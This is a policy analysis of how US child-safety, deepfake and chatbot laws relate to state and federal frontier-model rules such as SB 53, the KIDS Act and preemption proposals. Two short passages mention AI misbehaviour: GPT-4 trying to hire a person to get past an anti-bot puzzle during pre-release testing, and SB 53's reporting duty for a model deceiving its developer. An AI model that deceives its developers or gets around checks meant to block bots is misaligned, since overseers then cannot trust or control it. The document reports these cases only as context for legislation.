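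California's Adam's Law, for example, will by default stop a child's chatbot after two hours a day. A company can follow both that rule and the federal one, and the California rule protects children more, so it should survive preemption. A company might still argue that a strict state duty obstructs Congress's choice of a milder one, but the clause on greater protection makes that argument hard to win. The Center for Democracy and Technology, often a critic of children's online bills, called the preemption "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

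The vote also weakened the White House's offer. The KIDS Act contained versions of two of the three measures the White House had offered in June, the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, and the House had passed them without blocking state AI laws. If Congress could protect children without preemption, supporters of those measures had less reason to accept preemption in exchange.

### The Senate's rival bills

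Blackburn, Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal opposed the House package because it left out the duty of care from the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate bill would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when they design features, while the House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a list of harms. A company could meet the House standard by enforcing a sensible policy, even if the problem was the design of its product.

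On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version by voice vote, together with three bills on AI, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

| Bill | What it would do | Result on 5 August |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Duty of care for social media, games, messaging and video services | Approved |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent for teenagers' accounts; family accounts; crisis referrals, with notice to linked parents | Approved |
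| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising to minors on chatbots; limits on what a chatbot remembers about them | Approved |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | A study of AI toys and a plan for regulating them | Approved |
| SCREEN Act | Age verification for pornography sites | 15 to 13 in favour, but too few senators attended in person, so it needs another vote |

Fairplay, a group that campaigns against commercial exploitation of children, preferred the Senate's approach. Its *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026) called the Senate's KOSA the most protective of the children's bills. NetChoice said the bill would give officials more say over what children read, Birnbaum reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026).

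Liu reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) that a coalition of civil-rights groups objected to the package because it improved privacy for people under 18 but set no enforceable federal AI rules on transparency, discrimination or personal data for everyone else. Cruz said the next steps were a vote of the full Senate and negotiations with the House.

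### Federal bills on frontier models

On 4 June 2026, six days before the White House's exchange was reported, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first detailed House proposal on frontier models in this period. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights, serious incidents and the dangers of using a model inside the company. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, whereas California's law caps them at $1 million per violation.

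The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The draft's text does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Still, this is a better deal for frontier safety than the White House's, because a federal frontier law would replace the states' laws.

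Most child-safety laws would probably survive the draft without an exemption. Criminal bans on making or sharing deepfakes regulate the use of AI, and rules on how a chatbot treats a child regulate its deployment. It is less clear whether laws on how a company builds a model would survive, such as a requirement to keep CSAM out of training data.

AI-safety groups nevertheless cited children when they attacked the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. This is a fair criticism of what the draft omits but a weaker argument against preemption, since the draft as written leaves most of those state laws alone. Opponents argued that the preemption would reach further in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that favours AI regulation,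 ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws.

In the Senate, Cruz began working on catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who had worked with Cruz on the Take It Down Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on their talks in September. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

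A power to block a release would go further than any of the three state frontier laws, since California and Illinois both dropped proposed bans on releasing dangerous models. The senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

Child safety also affected the timing. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's bills instead. The session might have achieved little anyway, since the senators still had no public text in mid-September.

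### Before the new Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. The KIDS Act has passed only the House, and the rival Senate bills still need a full Senate vote. The frontier proposals, which by November also included the FRONTIER Act and Trahan's revisions to the House draft, are further behind. By early December, Congress had apparently passed none of these measures and had not enacted the three-year exchange.

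The executive order does not expire with this Congress, so the administration can keep challenging state laws in court. The New York and Illinois frontier laws and California's Adam's Law all take effect in January, although many of their duties start later.

Democratic control will probably make it harder to preempt state laws on children, since Pallone and Cantwell both fought to protect those laws. Its effect on frontier-model laws is less clear. Trahan and Klobuchar have been willing to negotiate over a federal standard that displaces state ones, and any bill they write will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

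## Why these laws passed first, and who backed them

David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, defended preemption by citing 1,200 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026, as Hayden noted in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). Most such bills fail, and most of those that pass impose no requirements on AI companies. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), states had enacted 136 (12 percent) of that year's 1,136 AI bills by late November.

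| What the 2025 laws mainly do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 65 |
| Put duties on private companies that develop or use AI | 26 |
| Put duties only on government bodies | 19 |
| Create no duties, such as setting up a study group | 26 |

Of the 26 laws that bind companies, only California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* raised the year's totals slightly, to 144 laws, 67 of them on deepfakes.

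These numbers are evidence that laws on deepfakes came first, but not that laws protecting children did. Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, counted 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, of which 82 concerned deepfakes. Thirty of those covered political deepfakes, 29 covered sexual deepfakes of adults and 26 covered CSAM. Slightly more laws, 85, dealt with governments' own use of AI or set up committees to study it. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) found that child safety was the fourth most common subject of bills introduced in 2025, with 72 bills compared with 223 on public-sector use.

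The share of bills enacted in each subject would best show which were easiest to pass, but the trackers disagree too much to establish it. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 bills on NCII and CSAM in 2025, none of them signed by late June. Ryan reports that Ballotpedia counted 64 deepfake laws enacted by late July of that year. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* puts the success rate of bills regulating deepfakes at about 8 percent, lower than MultiState's rate for all AI bills, but CAID's tracker evidently misses many enacted laws.

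### What studies of legislators found

Regulating AI businesses divided the parties even before ChatGPT. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, and more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators. They compared bills that protected the public from misuse or discrimination with the rest, many of which promoted economic development. Republicans had an 84 percent chance of voting for the protective bills, compared with nearly 100 percent for Democrats. Party made no clear difference to votes on the other bills.

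Deepfake laws have mostly avoided this split. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) found that 83 of 174 laws had sponsors from both parties, 47 had only Democratic sponsors and 34 had only Republican sponsors. Election-deepfake laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, so this agreement doesn't depend on a law being about children.

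Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that advocates of a new issue go "subsystem shopping", attaching it to whichever established policy area will give it the easiest passage. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first warned of racial bias and met resistance. They then dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased, kept a requirement to open it to public inspection, and won a unanimous vote. By contrast, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines in 2021.

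None of their four cases concerned deepfakes or children, but the idea fits what happened in Virginia well, where Simon added deepfakes to an existing law on revenge porn. The sponsors of the combined bills of 2026 tried something similar by attaching rules on frontier models to child safety measures. They had less success, partly because the White House judged the bills by their rules on frontier models.

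*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on whether stories win legislators' attention. In late 2021, the researchers emailed about 7,300 state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank helping with the study. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked a link or signed up for a webinar. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, which treats the two as equally effective.

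One story in the experiment was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about competition with China. Legislators were about as interested in economic themes as in ethical ones. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a named victim has a special effect on legislators, although it measured clicks rather than votes.

Child protection may have more influence on which states act. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) compared 385 bills and found that wealthier, younger and more Democratic states introduced the most. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) found that conservative states tended to focus on narrow harms such as child exploitation. Texas introduced 19 bills on child safety, biometrics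 and deepfakes in 2025 and passed five. A child-safety bill is one of the few kinds of AI bill that a Republican legislator who distrusts general AI regulation can easily support.

### Five possible causes

Five causes could explain why laws on some AI harms passed early. They usually occurred together, so the cases where one was missing are the most useful for judging which mattered.

| Possible cause | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
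|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Take It Down Act; South Korea's 2024 law; California's chatbot laws | General rules in China and the EU; the children's bills that stalled in Congress |
| Existing offences to amend | Virginia's 2019 law; state laws on AI-made CSAM | Chatbot laws; Britain's offences on AI tools |
| Low cost to developers | Most state deepfake laws; Take It Down Act; South Korea's laws | The EU's ban on nudification systems; Adam's Law |
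| Weak organised opposition | Laws on sexual deepfakes | Laws on election deepfakes; chatbot laws |
| Public image of children | Chatbot laws of 2026; undercover policing in South Korea | Virginia's 2019 law; Britain's 2025 offence; laws on election deepfakes |

Existing offences seem to best explain the order in which these laws passed. States began passing revenge-porn laws in the early 2010s, while Congress repeatedly failed to pass a national one, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). Most states therefore had a statute to amend when deepfakes appeared, according to MultiState's *Combating Sexual Deepfakes*, while federal law had no equivalent crime. Virginia acted in 2019 and Congress in 2025, though the victims were the same kind of people. This comparison is imperfect because Congress is also slower than the states on most subjects.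 Existing law also explains the timing of election deepfake laws, since states already regulated campaign advertising.

Cost explains more about what the laws contain. In MultiState's November count, 81 percent of the 2025 laws put no duties on private developers or users of AI. States that did regulate the technology mostly targeted tools with no legitimate purpose. A Texas law covers AI systems that someone develops or distributes with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, and a Tennessee law covers tools designed to create it, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026). Neither law covers a general-purpose image generator. Arkansas's law goes further and can apply to the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards", according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

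Bills that burdened companies are the best test of whether children's public image matters. In 2025, New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots, but no state enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Virginia's governor vetoed such a bill, and Colorado postponed the law it had passed in 2024. Algorithmic discrimination also has victims, such as people wrongly refused a job by software, and laws against discrimination are decades old, so sympathy for children may account for part of the difference.

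But the chatbot laws were also much narrower, and New York's has no special rules for minors. That year, states also passed narrow laws unrelated to children, such as bans on chatbots that pose as nurses. Whether a bill was narrow therefore explains these results at least as well as whether it protected children.

Most of the American laws probably would not have passed without victims, but victims alone were not enough. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (December 2024) reported a study that found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual images of 26 members of Congress on deepfake sites. Twenty-five of the 26 were women. Few victims are better placed to get a law passed than members of Congress, yet the House has still not voted on the DEFIANCE Act.

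Companies mostly fight the bills that would cost them money, so opposition is hard to separate from cost. Election deepfake laws are the exception, because 33 states passed them despite lawsuits from satirists and X.

### How the theories did

Kingdon's account works well for South Korea in 2020 and for the Take It Down Act, where a draft or an older bill was available when public anger rose. It does worse with incidents that led to no law. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed the company's research on teenagers, and senators had a bill ready within months. Congress has still not passed a law to protect children from addictive social media, as Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) complain in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*. Kingdon could answer that the politics were not ready, but this is hard to show except by pointing to the bill's failure.

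Entman's theory of framing, which holds that the way a problem is described shapes the remedies people propose, explains these laws better. The story told about Aledo largely left out the maker of the AI tool, and so did the Take It Down Act. In the Grok scandal, the company's own software made the pictures, and the EU then wrote a rule that covers companies' software.

Schneider and Ingram's theory correctly predicts prison terms for individuals and light duties for developers in South Korea and most American states. It doesn't fit the EU's fines of up to 7 percent of turnover or election-deepfake laws, which mainly benefit politicians. Punctuated equilibrium fits the timing, since 87 percent of state deepfake laws date from 2024 or later, by Ryan's count. By late July 2026, states had passed 58 more that year, slightly fewer than at the same point in 2025. But better image generators could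 explain the surge equally well.

### Who backed the laws

| Group | What it mainly wants | Where it differs from its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and victims | Fast removal of images, safer products, the right to sue | Some want to ban companion chatbots for minors; others prefer safety testing |
| Prosecutors and state attorneys general | Crimes that are easier to prove | They want to keep state powers that a federal deal might remove |
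| Child-protection charities | Stronger CSAM laws, duties on platforms | Some would accept weaker encryption, which privacy groups would not |
| Women's organisations | Laws based on consent that also protect adults | They object when the debate is only about schoolgirls |
| Religious and family conservatives | Age checks, parental control, limits on pornography | Many want to restrict lawful pornography as well |
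| AI-safety groups | Rules for frontier models | Their main concern is catastrophe, which most of the other groups rarely mention |
| AI and platform companies | Narrow duties that are the same everywhere | They support removal rules but resist lawsuits and bans |

Prosecutors have sought help from companies as well as new criminal laws. Forty-seven attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies, urging them to stop helping people find and pay for deepfake pornography, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, campaigns for laws on both sexual and election deepfakes and has drafted model legislation, Pluribus News reported. Its involvement is one reason to doubt that a child-protection movement alone produced the deepfake laws.

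Family conservatives disagree only partly with the White House over preemption. Hayden accepts that a federal AI standard could be useful and prefers Blackburn's draft, which would let states protect children and consumers more strongly. An AI-safety group that supported the same position could still see every state frontier-model law preempted, depending on how Congress defined consumer protection.

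Common Sense Media works both with and against the industry. The Oak Foundation, a charitable funder, paid for its 2026 policy report. According to that report, Google and Meta both supported AB 1043, a 2025 California law. It requires app stores and operating systems to tell apps a child's age, based on what a parent has declared. Most of the work falls on whoever runs the app store, usually Apple or Google in the case of Meta's apps. We therefore can't infer much from Meta's support about whether it would accept duties on its own products.

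The best-known campaign funds came out of the wider fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The group's early advertisements backed Blackburn, so Anthropic's money helped a senator known mostly for child safety. Meta started its own political committee in 2025 and listed parents' control over children's use of AI among the committee's aims. Companies on both sides of the debate over regulating frontier AI evidently find it useful to be associated with child protection.

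### What polls can show

Polls find strong support for protecting children, but the questions are often hard to answer no to. In Common Sense Media's own polling, 95 percent of adults agreed that children need protection from certain online material and features. Support was lower for specific measures with drawbacks. Just over six in ten backed age verification for social media and online games, and just over half backed it for AI.

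Support for AI rules in general is also high. Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 state legislative offices whether AI's benefits are "tremendous" and its social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address", or whether those risks are "a major concern". Seventy-three percent chose the second option, including 70 percent of Republicans. But only about 2 percent of the offices they contacted took part, and those that did were probably more interested in AI than most.

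None of these questions makes people choose between child safety and protection from a catastrophe. The Utah poll on HB 286 comes closest because it covered a bill that contained both, and more than 90 percent of voters favoured every part. If that result is typical, the level of public support doesn't explain why legislators passed child-safety laws and left frontier models for later. How strongly people feel might explain it, since a parent whose child has died is more likely to travel to a hearing than someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

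### Protecting children, or protecting women and girls

The same fake nude can count as child abuse or as violence against women, and legislators have written different laws depending on which they had in mind. Britain's 2026 Act, the clearest example, sets a lower maximum sentence for nudification tools than for CSAM generators and makes only the generators illegal to possess.

When campaigners described the abuse as violence against women, legislatures mostly wrote offences that protect either adults or people of any age. South Korea's 2020 law, which has no age limit, followed a petition that used those words. The EU put its rule on sharing sexual deepfakes in a directive on violence against women. In Britain, Charlotte Owen's campaign led to an offence of creating such a deepfake of an adult without consent, whatever the maker's motive.

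Framing these laws as child protection has led to heavier penalties, age checks, parental controls and limits on chatbots. Much of this does not help adult victims. South Korea's Assembly, for example, authorised undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against children more than three years before it voted to allow them in cases with adult victims.

The two frames can also support the same law. The British government announced its ban on nudification tools as part of a strategy on violence against women and girls, after the Children's Commissioner had called for a ban to protect children. Most American states have avoided choosing between them by passing separate laws on CSAM and on intimate images of adults. The women's frame also has a gap, because some victims are male, including the boys whose faces James Strahler put into sexual videos.

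### Was it a moral panic?

Some of Cohen's elements of a moral panic are present. There was real concern and near-unanimous agreement, and the early laws targeted people with no political support. But a panic should fade quickly, and states are still passing deepfake laws at close to last year's rate. Later campaigns also took on OpenAI, X and Google, which can fight back.

Advocates have exaggerated. Hayden wrote that xAI had produced about 23,000 images containing CSAM in 11 days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number by extrapolating from a sample. It counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, many of which may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Hayden also wrote that a chatbot "convinced" Sewell Setzer to take his own life, but the chatbot objected to his talk of suicide in the messages quoted in California's bill analysis.

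A similar error appears in Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, an article by a teenage campaigner against the 2025 moratorium. She cited 4,700 reports in 2023 of CSAM "created with AI", but NCMEC's figure covers any report with some connection to generative AI.

The harm is real despite the exaggerated totals. The school cases in the United States and South Korea had hundreds of victims. A law that punishes someone for publishing a fake nude of a classmate is proportionate even if such cases are rare, because it places almost no burden on anyone else.

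The charge of panic is more persuasive when a law restricts many people who have done no harm. The evidence that chatbots cause suicides still consists mainly of individual cases, and courts haven't decided most of them. That evidence is enough to justify requiring a crisis protocol, but weak support for barring all teenagers from companion chatbots, as the GUARD Act would. South Korea's 2026 bill is even harder to defend as a response to harm, since it could send someone to prison for watching realistic pornography of an adult who doesn't exist.

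## Did child-safety laws help or distort frontier-model rules?

A law on fake nudes or chatbots can be proportionate and still affect what legislators do about frontier models. The texts of the laws, however, mostly support the view that child safety and frontier-model regulation developed separately. Some people think instead that child safety made it easier to pass rules on catastrophic risk, and others think it diverted attention from them and set bad precedents.

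### The case for help

Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* points out that the first harms the public blamed on general-purpose chatbots were teenage suicides, not the biological weapons or cyberattacks that safety researchers had warned about. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, said that concern for children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when much of the talk had been about beating China.

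Weiss preferred the original version of AB 1064, which required safety audits, to the narrower bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. He compared AI models to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling. He argued that requiring developers to ask what harm a product could do and how to stop it would benefit everyone, not only children.

In the same article, Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favoured regulating how companies build their products over regulating each harm, because the first approach also covers risks that nobody has thought of yet. She added that adults are "equally vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion", so a rule against manipulative flattery would protect them too.

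These arguments support the process of testing more than any particular test. A car-seat test simulates a known kind of accident. Checking whether a chatbot flatters a lonely teenager doesn't show whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. A company could reuse its testing staff, written records and rule that someone reviews the results before release. But the largest developers already had such routines for catastrophic risk, so the main gain would be at smaller chatbot companies, which don't build frontier models.

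The evidence that child safety built alliances is better. Common Sense Media supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, chaired that committee, which in July 2025 added a requirement to SB 53 for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. In September 2026 Newsom signed another of her bills, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill.

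OpenAI's change of position is also consistent with the view that child-safety laws helped frontier-model rules, since a company that has accepted audits of its children's products has less reason to refuse audits of its models. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In January 2026 the company joined Common Sense Media in backing the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure that would have required published child-safety policies and independent audits. A few months later it supported the Illinois bill, which required audits of frontier developers.

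But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI also wanted the Illinois bill as part of a de facto national standard, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". That would have been reason enough to support the bill even without the ballot measure.

The negotiators in the Senate talks on frontier models may have borrowed a term from child safety. Stan reported that they wanted to give AI companies a "duty of care", the phrase at the centre of the Kids Online Safety Act. This is weak evidence of influence, since the phrase comes from negligence law. Cruz and Klobuchar's earlier work together on the Take It Down Act probably matters more, because they were already used to negotiating with each other.

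### The case for distortion

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer he was glad that policymakers took child safety seriously. But he worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules that make frontier companies disclose their safety and security practices and submit them to audits, and that cover risks to children in the same framework.

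By that standard, California's frontier law, SB 53, is also part of the patchwork. It covers only catastrophic risk, so a company has to look to other laws for its duties to children. Brundage's worry therefore applies as much to frontier-model laws as to child-safety laws, and it partly supports bills that cover both, like Utah's.

The history of AB 1064 gives the distortion argument more support. The bill still included registration and audit duties when the Assembly passed it in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (AB 1064)* (2025), but the final version dropped them. Amendments on 5 September also removed its whistleblower protections, as the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) shows. Bargaining removed the parts most useful for frontier safety and left a restriction on one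 kind of product.

Most deepfake laws put duties on users and platforms, and a frontier developer can usually comply without changing how it trains or tests a model. This focus distorted frontier-model rules only if legislators would otherwise have regulated developers, and nothing suggests that Virginia was about to do so in 2019.

Exemptions from preemption are a more serious problem. Legislators find bereaved parents harder to refuse than almost anyone else, and if Congress exempts child-safety laws, those parents have less reason to oppose a bill that displaces state frontier laws. The federal bargain of June 2026 offered roughly these terms. So far, however, the alliance between child-safety advocates and supporters of frontier laws has protected those laws more than the exemptions have exposed them to preemption. Parents and child-safety groups helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, which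 would have covered frontier laws as well.

A different risk comes from the courts. In a letter against AB 1064, CCIA (2025), the computer industry's trade association, argued that children have a First Amendment right to receive information. It compared the bill to California's law on violent video games, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. If a state loses a case over a children's chatbot law, the ruling could also limit what the state may require of frontier developers.

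A 2022 California law shows how this could happen. It required companies to assess the risks to children before launching many kinds of online service. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept that requirement blocked, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give their opinion on which content might harm children. A frontier developer could cite the ruling to challenge a duty to publish its risk assessments. SB 53 should be easier to defend, since it covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and does not require companies to judge lawful speech.

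Leicht argues in *AI & Child Safety* that children will get around age checks by lying about their age, switching accounts or pestering their parents for an adult one. Leicht also expects others to move to less responsible services, as happened with pornography after Louisiana restricted it. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, adds that a chatbot has no fixed stock of content, so nobody can calculate what share of it is sexual. The Texas law upheld in *Paxton* requires that calculation for websites. These are good reasons to doubt that age checks protect children, but the problems affect frontier safety only indirectly, if users move to developers with weaker safeguards.

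### The case for separate development

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, eight months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. After vetoing the bill, Newsom appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. Wiener then put the report's recommendations into SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

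Later frontier laws followed the same model. Dunne (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set", with shared definitions and core duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis on published safety frameworks in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. These laws and bills could have come about without any laws on deepfakes or chatbots.

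The technical work differs too. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that existing AI safety research makes assumptions that do not fit the legal and ethical limits on work against child sexual abuse. For example, Britain has a legal defence for people who test models for CSAM, which people testing for catastrophic risk rarely need. Expertise in one field is therefore less useful in the other than Weiss's argument suggests.

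Frontier safety and child protection were not kept completely separate. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 and then argued for state bills that combined the two. The EU regulates both in its AI Act.

### Where four duties came from

If child-safety laws accustomed legislators to regulating AI companies, the duties typically imposed on those companies should have appeared in child-safety laws before they appeared in frontier bills. Drafters of frontier bills might also have cited the child-safety laws as precedents.

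AI companies were the first to test their models before release. OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4 in a document published with the model in 2023. In one test, which the California committee's analysis also describes, the model tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have legally required risk assessments before release. SB 53 is weaker because it requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments that their own frameworks call for.

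California's Adam's Law goes further than SB 53 on this point by requiring a chatbot company that admits children to assess the risks to them, whatever its own policy says. The California Assembly's *AB 2023 (Wicks and Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill, describes the aim as making chatbots "safe by design", which is Livingstone's approach. The 2022 law on online services had a similar requirement before any of these AI bills, but SB 53's findings, which explain the statute's purpose, do not mention it.

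Published safety plans for frontier models also began as company policy. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and other developers followed. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had voluntarily made such plans an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

Utah's bill then applied the idea from frontier safety to child safety. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover. The Utah Legislature text repeats all ten, in nearly the same words, for its public safety plan. Its child protection plan keeps seven, but replaces the requirement on capability thresholds with a plain duty to assess risks. The three it leaves out are the security of model weights, the company's internal use of its models, and the review of risks when deciding whether to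 release a model. The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, also cited the companies' voluntary plans as a precedent, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

Incident reporting is the exception, because NCMEC's CyberTipline is more than twenty years older than any frontier bill. Its reports usually concern a crime by a user, whereas SB 53 covers events such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The experts' report cited precedents from other fields, such as systems that collect reports of medical complications and equipment malfunctions. Neither SB 53's findings nor the committee's explanation of the bill's reporting rules mentions the CyberTipline.

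The CyberTipline's AI figures were confusing because reports used a single tick-box for AI. SB 53 avoids part of that problem by requiring companies to explain in each report why the event qualifies for reporting and whether it involved their internal use of a model.

Outside audits appeared first in a frontier-model bill. California's legislature approved SB 1047, which required yearly audits, about six months before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added audits to SB 53, it cited SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the experts' report. That report had argued that outside scrutiny of the energy industry's internal research could have reduced long-term damage. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the audits were later removed.

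Illinois enacted its audit requirement two months before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that a developer must also send the audit report to a state agency and the attorney general.

The table compares a frontier-model law and a child-safety law for each duty.

| Duty | Law | Regulated party | Trigger | What it must do | Enforcer |
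|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | SB 53 | Large frontier developers | New or substantially changed frontier model | Publish summaries of risk assessments made under its own framework | Attorney general |
| Testing before release | Adam's Law | Chatbot operators that allow children | New or substantially changed chatbot | Assess the risks to children | Public prosecutors, harmed children |
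| Published plan | SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Passing the computing and revenue thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general |
| Published plan | SB 243 | Companion-chatbot operators | Offering a companion chatbot | Publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Injured users |
| Incident report | SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general |
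| Incident report | Federal CSAM reporting law | Online services | Learning of apparent CSAM | Report it to the CyberTipline | Federal government |
| Outside audit | Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Hire an auditor; publish a summary and a redacted report | Attorney general |
| Outside audit | Adam's Law | Chatbot operators | By 2029 for larger companies, then every two years | Submit to an audit; publish a summary | Public prosecutors, harmed children |

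California legislators had already voted for audits of frontier developers, so the children's bills did not accustom them to audits. The clearest copying in these texts is from frontier safety to child safety. If child-safety laws helped frontier rules, it was probably by attracting attention and allies rather than by supplying the wording.

### The missing comparison

Citations record only the precedents that drafters chose to mention. A legislator may have grown comfortable with regulating AI companies while working on a chatbot bill, and no committee analysis would record that change. Companies may also have made concessions in private.

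Nobody can observe what the California legislature would have done in 2025 without its child-safety bills. Comparing states helps little, because all three states with frontier laws and nearly all the states without them have laws on sexual deepfakes. The three frontier laws are also so similar that they hardly count as independent cases.

The EU is the closest available comparison because its duties for general-purpose models became law two years before its ban on nudification tools. A legislature can therefore regulate the most powerful models without first passing an AI law on child safety, but the EU case doesn't show whether such a law would have sped up or slowed down the EU's rules for these models.

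Voting records could help answer the question if they showed that legislators who worked on children's chatbot bills were later more likely than similar colleagues to support frontier bills. But frontier bills have often passed by huge margins, including a unanimous vote in the Illinois House, so the votes may differ too little for this comparison. Interviews with the people who drafted and negotiated the bills would probably reveal more.
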